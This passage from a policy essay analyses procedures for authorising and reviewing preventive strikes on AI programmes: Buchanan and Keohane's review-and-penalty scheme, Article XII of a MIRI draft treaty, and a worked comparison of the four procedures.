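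*Unpacking the Cues*, by Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, describes a later experiment on a hypothetical Trump administration proposal for a safe zone in Syria. The experiment examined how confidence in Trump affected people's responses. It also tested UN and NATO backing separately, which is useful because NATO is closer than the UN to Thompson's club of like-minded states.

The East Timor result suggests that authorisation could help, since endorsement influenced people who distrusted the leader asking for war. They resemble the foreign observers who would doubt a threat claim about AI. But UN approval may not sway people who don't value the UN, and the participants in both experiments were Americans judging American interventions. People can also support a war without believing the reason given for it, and neither experiment shows whether a foreign government would later admit inspectors from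 the country that attacked.

### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that preventive force can be justified only within rules and institutions that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attack while avoiding unacceptable risks from inaction. They wanted a procedure that could authorise such force without relying on the attacker's good faith.

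Under their scheme, a state that wanted to attack would first show its evidence to other states and agree to a later review. After the attack, an impartial body would investigate whether the state's claim was true. If the claim was false or the force unjustified, the attacker would face penalties such as compensation. States that opposed an attack would also have to answer for their decision, since people can die when a justified attack is blocked. If the Security Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

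Penalties matter most when a state's justification for attacking is a pretext. Suppose a state expects to gain $20 billion by destroying a competitor's data centre, reviewers have an even chance of exposing a false claim, and the penalty is $50 billion. The expected penalty is $25 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the attack is not worthwhile. If the state can block the review, the expected penalty falls to zero.

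A state that sincerely thinks there is a 60% chance that the programme is dangerous would expect to pay $10 billion (a 40% chance of paying $25 billion if its claim is false). That would hardly deter a government that fears a catastrophe. Penalties of this kind would therefore do much more to prevent pretexts than honest errors. They could still make claims more credible, because accepting them in advance would show that the state expected the review to go well. Errors have to be caught mainly by checking the evidence the state presents before it acts.

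The scheme has several critics, including Steven Lee, who disputes in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that it could justify preventive force. One moral objection is that the target has not yet done anything wrong. A careful procedure can make it more likely that the danger is real, but the engineers at the targeted site have still attacked nobody. Defenders can reply that states routinely restrict dangerous activities before anyone gets hurt, though they seldom use military force to do so.

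A practical objection is that powerful states may refuse to pay. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua never collected damages. Iraq did pay about $52 billion for its invasion of Kuwait, but it had lost a war and was under sanctions. A deposit paid before the attack would make compensation easier to collect, but great powers might not agree to one.

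Relying on a coalition of democracies to approve strikes as a fallback would probably fail for AI. If the United States' democratic allies approved a strike on a Chinese programme, Beijing would see it much as it would see a strike by the United States alone. Thompson's reasoning suggests that undecided governments would also learn little from the allies' approval. Including India or Brazil might make the coalition's approval more informative, provided they could stop the coalition from acting.

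AI also makes both authorisation and review harder. If the accuser shows its evidence to other governments, the target may learn of it and copy its model to another site before anyone votes. A small panel sworn to secrecy could reduce this risk, but other governments would then have to trust the panel. After a strike, reviewers would find it much easier to check whether the target had broken a numerical limit than to check what its unfinished model would have done.

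### What Article XII permits

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into sites open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

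Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware, against work on superintelligence. It resembles MAIM, except that states would have agreed beforehand on what is forbidden. Scher and colleagues wrote the threat into the treaty openly because they think clarity makes it a better deterrent, and because doing so let them add safeguards against misuse.

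The Article appeals to the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but sets several conditions.

The draft lets a member act when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is carrying out, or is about to carry out, prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. It does not assign anyone to decide whether the evidence is credible before the member acts. However, under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser would only have to show how large the training run was, not forecast what the finished model could do.

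This presumption improves on an open-ended threat claim because investigators can estimate a training run's size from chips, electricity use and records. But it also makes much ordinary work suspect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained above the limit by mid-2025. The presumption helps less with banned research, which has no comparable number. An accuser who thought a laboratory was secretly developing better training methods would still have to persuade others with evidence from informants and intercepted messages.

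Under the draft treaty, members should normally try sanctions, restrictions on trade, assets or visas, or an appeal to the Security Council before they act against an AI programme. But they may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the draft does not define. Almost any accusation about a training run under way could qualify. No clause requires the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, to approve an action beforehand, so a single member may bomb a data centre on its own judgement and explain its decision afterwards.

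Members may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing broader military objectives. The list omits crippling a commercial competitor, the motive people would most readily suspect in a dispute over AI. The general rule that actions must only prevent superintelligence probably covers this, but a drafter worried about suspicion in Beijing would do well to name it. Members must also minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves the attacker considerable discretion.

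The acting state must issue a public statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies the activities and assets it targeted, sets out the conditions for ending the action and promises to stop once they are met. It may delay the statement until security permits. This duty would make prolonged secret sabotage hard to reconcile with the treaty and would give other states a specific claim to check. But the acting state doesn't have to publish its evidence, which doubtful governments would most want to see.

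An action must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or loses the relevant chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. The United States and China can each veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff and withhold consent in the Executive Council, so either could block a certification that would require it to end its own campaign.

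Members agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. This promise would greatly reduce the risk of escalation if everyone kept it. But it covers only actions that meet the Article's requirements, and a state whose data centre has been attacked will probably conclude that the attack did not meet them.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the offender. These penalties are stronger than any the Security Council imposed on Israel after Osirak.

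### Who can block a finding

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, though others could join. All of its "proactive" decisions require consensus. The draft doesn't specify whether a finding against a member counts as proactive, and it has no rule requiring a state to recuse itself from its own case. If the finding counts, the accused state can block it by withholding consent. If it doesn't, no other voting rule covers it, and two members who disagree are tied. So neither the United States nor China could expect to face an adverse finding without agreeing to it.

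The consensus rule also applies to inspections before an attack. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days, and ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but if the site is in China, China has to vote for the inspection. The rule was meant to reassure the United States and China, but it lets either of them block an inspection that could settle the matter. If China refuses, the United States can still impose sanctions, trade restrictions or visa bans without Chinese consent, and may resort to force under Article XII if those fail. None of these measures would show whether the suspicion was right.

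By contrast, the United States and China could act against a smaller member without its consent. If Britain sabotaged a laboratory in India, they could inspect the site, rule against Britain and penalise it. Thompson's account suggests that other states would find such a ruling fairly persuasive, because the two seldom want the same thing. Other states might trust it less where the two share an interest, as they do in keeping newcomers out of advanced AI.

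Countries outside the treaty have even less protection. Article XII applies to them in full, although they never accepted the limits and have no right to join the review. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so exempting non-members would defeat the treaty's purpose. But a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, UN members' Charter duties override their other treaty obligations. A strike on a non-member would therefore need a separate legal basis, and the non-member would not have promised to refrain from reprisals.

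A state that leaves the agreement can still be targeted under Article XII if credible evidence later suggests that it is pursuing superintelligence. Before leaving, it must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and use that time to remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable under supervision.

Members at least accept these risks in advance. Buchanan and Keohane develop a related idea in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper on supplementing the Security Council. A government would agree beforehand to outside intervention on its territory under stated conditions. Prior consent makes an intervention easier to defend, because the intervention then enforces a promise. That consent would count for less here if a country joined mainly because staying out would leave it without AI chips and still open to attack.

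The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are less reassuring about cooperation. They include the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors. The inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show only that governments can carry out such measures, not that the measures work. But both cases suggest that using force to defend an inspection system may cause inspectors to lose access.

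### One accusation under four procedures

State A's intelligence service reports that State B has hidden a large group of AI chips in a mountain valley and begun a forbidden training run there that will finish in 60 days. The evidence is a defector's account and satellite images of a cooling plant. B says, truthfully, that the building is a weather-forecasting centre.

With no procedure for authorisation or review, A can attack within days. Its analysts are the only people who have examined the defector's story, and they may have been looking for a reason to believe it. Afterwards B shows journalists the wreckage of its weather computers. A's reputation suffers, and some countries may impose sanctions, but nobody has agreed on a penalty.

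If A goes to the Security Council, other governments can question the evidence and ask B to admit inspectors. Sixty days could be enough for this. In 2002, UN inspectors were at work in Iraq 19 days after the Council passed a resolution strengthening their powers. An inspection would probably clear B, and A would lose only some credibility. If B had a veto, though, it could block approval for force even if the accusation were true.

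Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, A must also agree before it attacks to a later review and possible penalties. This might deter A if it were using the defector as a pretext, but A would go ahead if it were merely mistaken. B's best hope would then be that the other states recognised the flaws in the evidence. After an attack, the reviewers could establish fairly quickly that the computers had been forecasting the weather, and A would owe compensation.

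Under the draft treaty, A could ask B for an explanation, wait up to five days and then request an inspection. If the United States and China both agreed, inspectors could reach the valley within about a week of the first complaint. A could instead declare an emergency and attack at once.

| Procedure | Speed | Who checks the evidence | Cost to A of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Days | A alone | Distrust, and whatever other states choose to impose |
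| Security Council approval | Weeks to months; never if a veto-holder objects | 15 states, and inspectors if B admits them | Mostly lost credibility, if the claim fails before an attack |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Probably weeks or more | Other states before, an impartial body after | Penalties agreed in advance, if anyone can collect them |
| Article XII | At once in an emergency; otherwise about a week or more | A alone, unless the Executive Council agrees to an inspection first; the Council after | From extra monitoring to sanctions, but none if A is on the Council and objects |

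If A's accusation is false and B has no veto, Security Council approval and Buchanan and Keohane's scheme are both clearly better than letting A decide. Article XII would do at least as well if A used the inspection procedure, but A doesn't have to use it. If the accusation is true and B is a great power, Article XII does better than Security Council approval. The Security Council can do nothing about the danger in that case, while Article XII lets A act and cite a published limit.

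In most cases there would be time for a five-day exchange and an inspection before a run produced anything much more capable than existing models, because a run that went well beyond the limit of 10²⁴ operations would usually last for weeks or months. The limit itself is deliberately low, and a large run could pass it far too quickly for any committee to act. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of them would pass the limit in under three hours. An accuser that had already lost track of the model's files could not count on having time for review, but bombing the building would not help it much either.

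The easiest repair to Article XII would be to bar the acting state from voting on its own case and let an outside panel break ties. A narrower definition of an emergency would help too, as would requiring the state to show its evidence to that panel before any attack that could wait a week. Smaller members would give up very little under these changes. The United States and China would give up the most, and the treaty cannot work without both of them.
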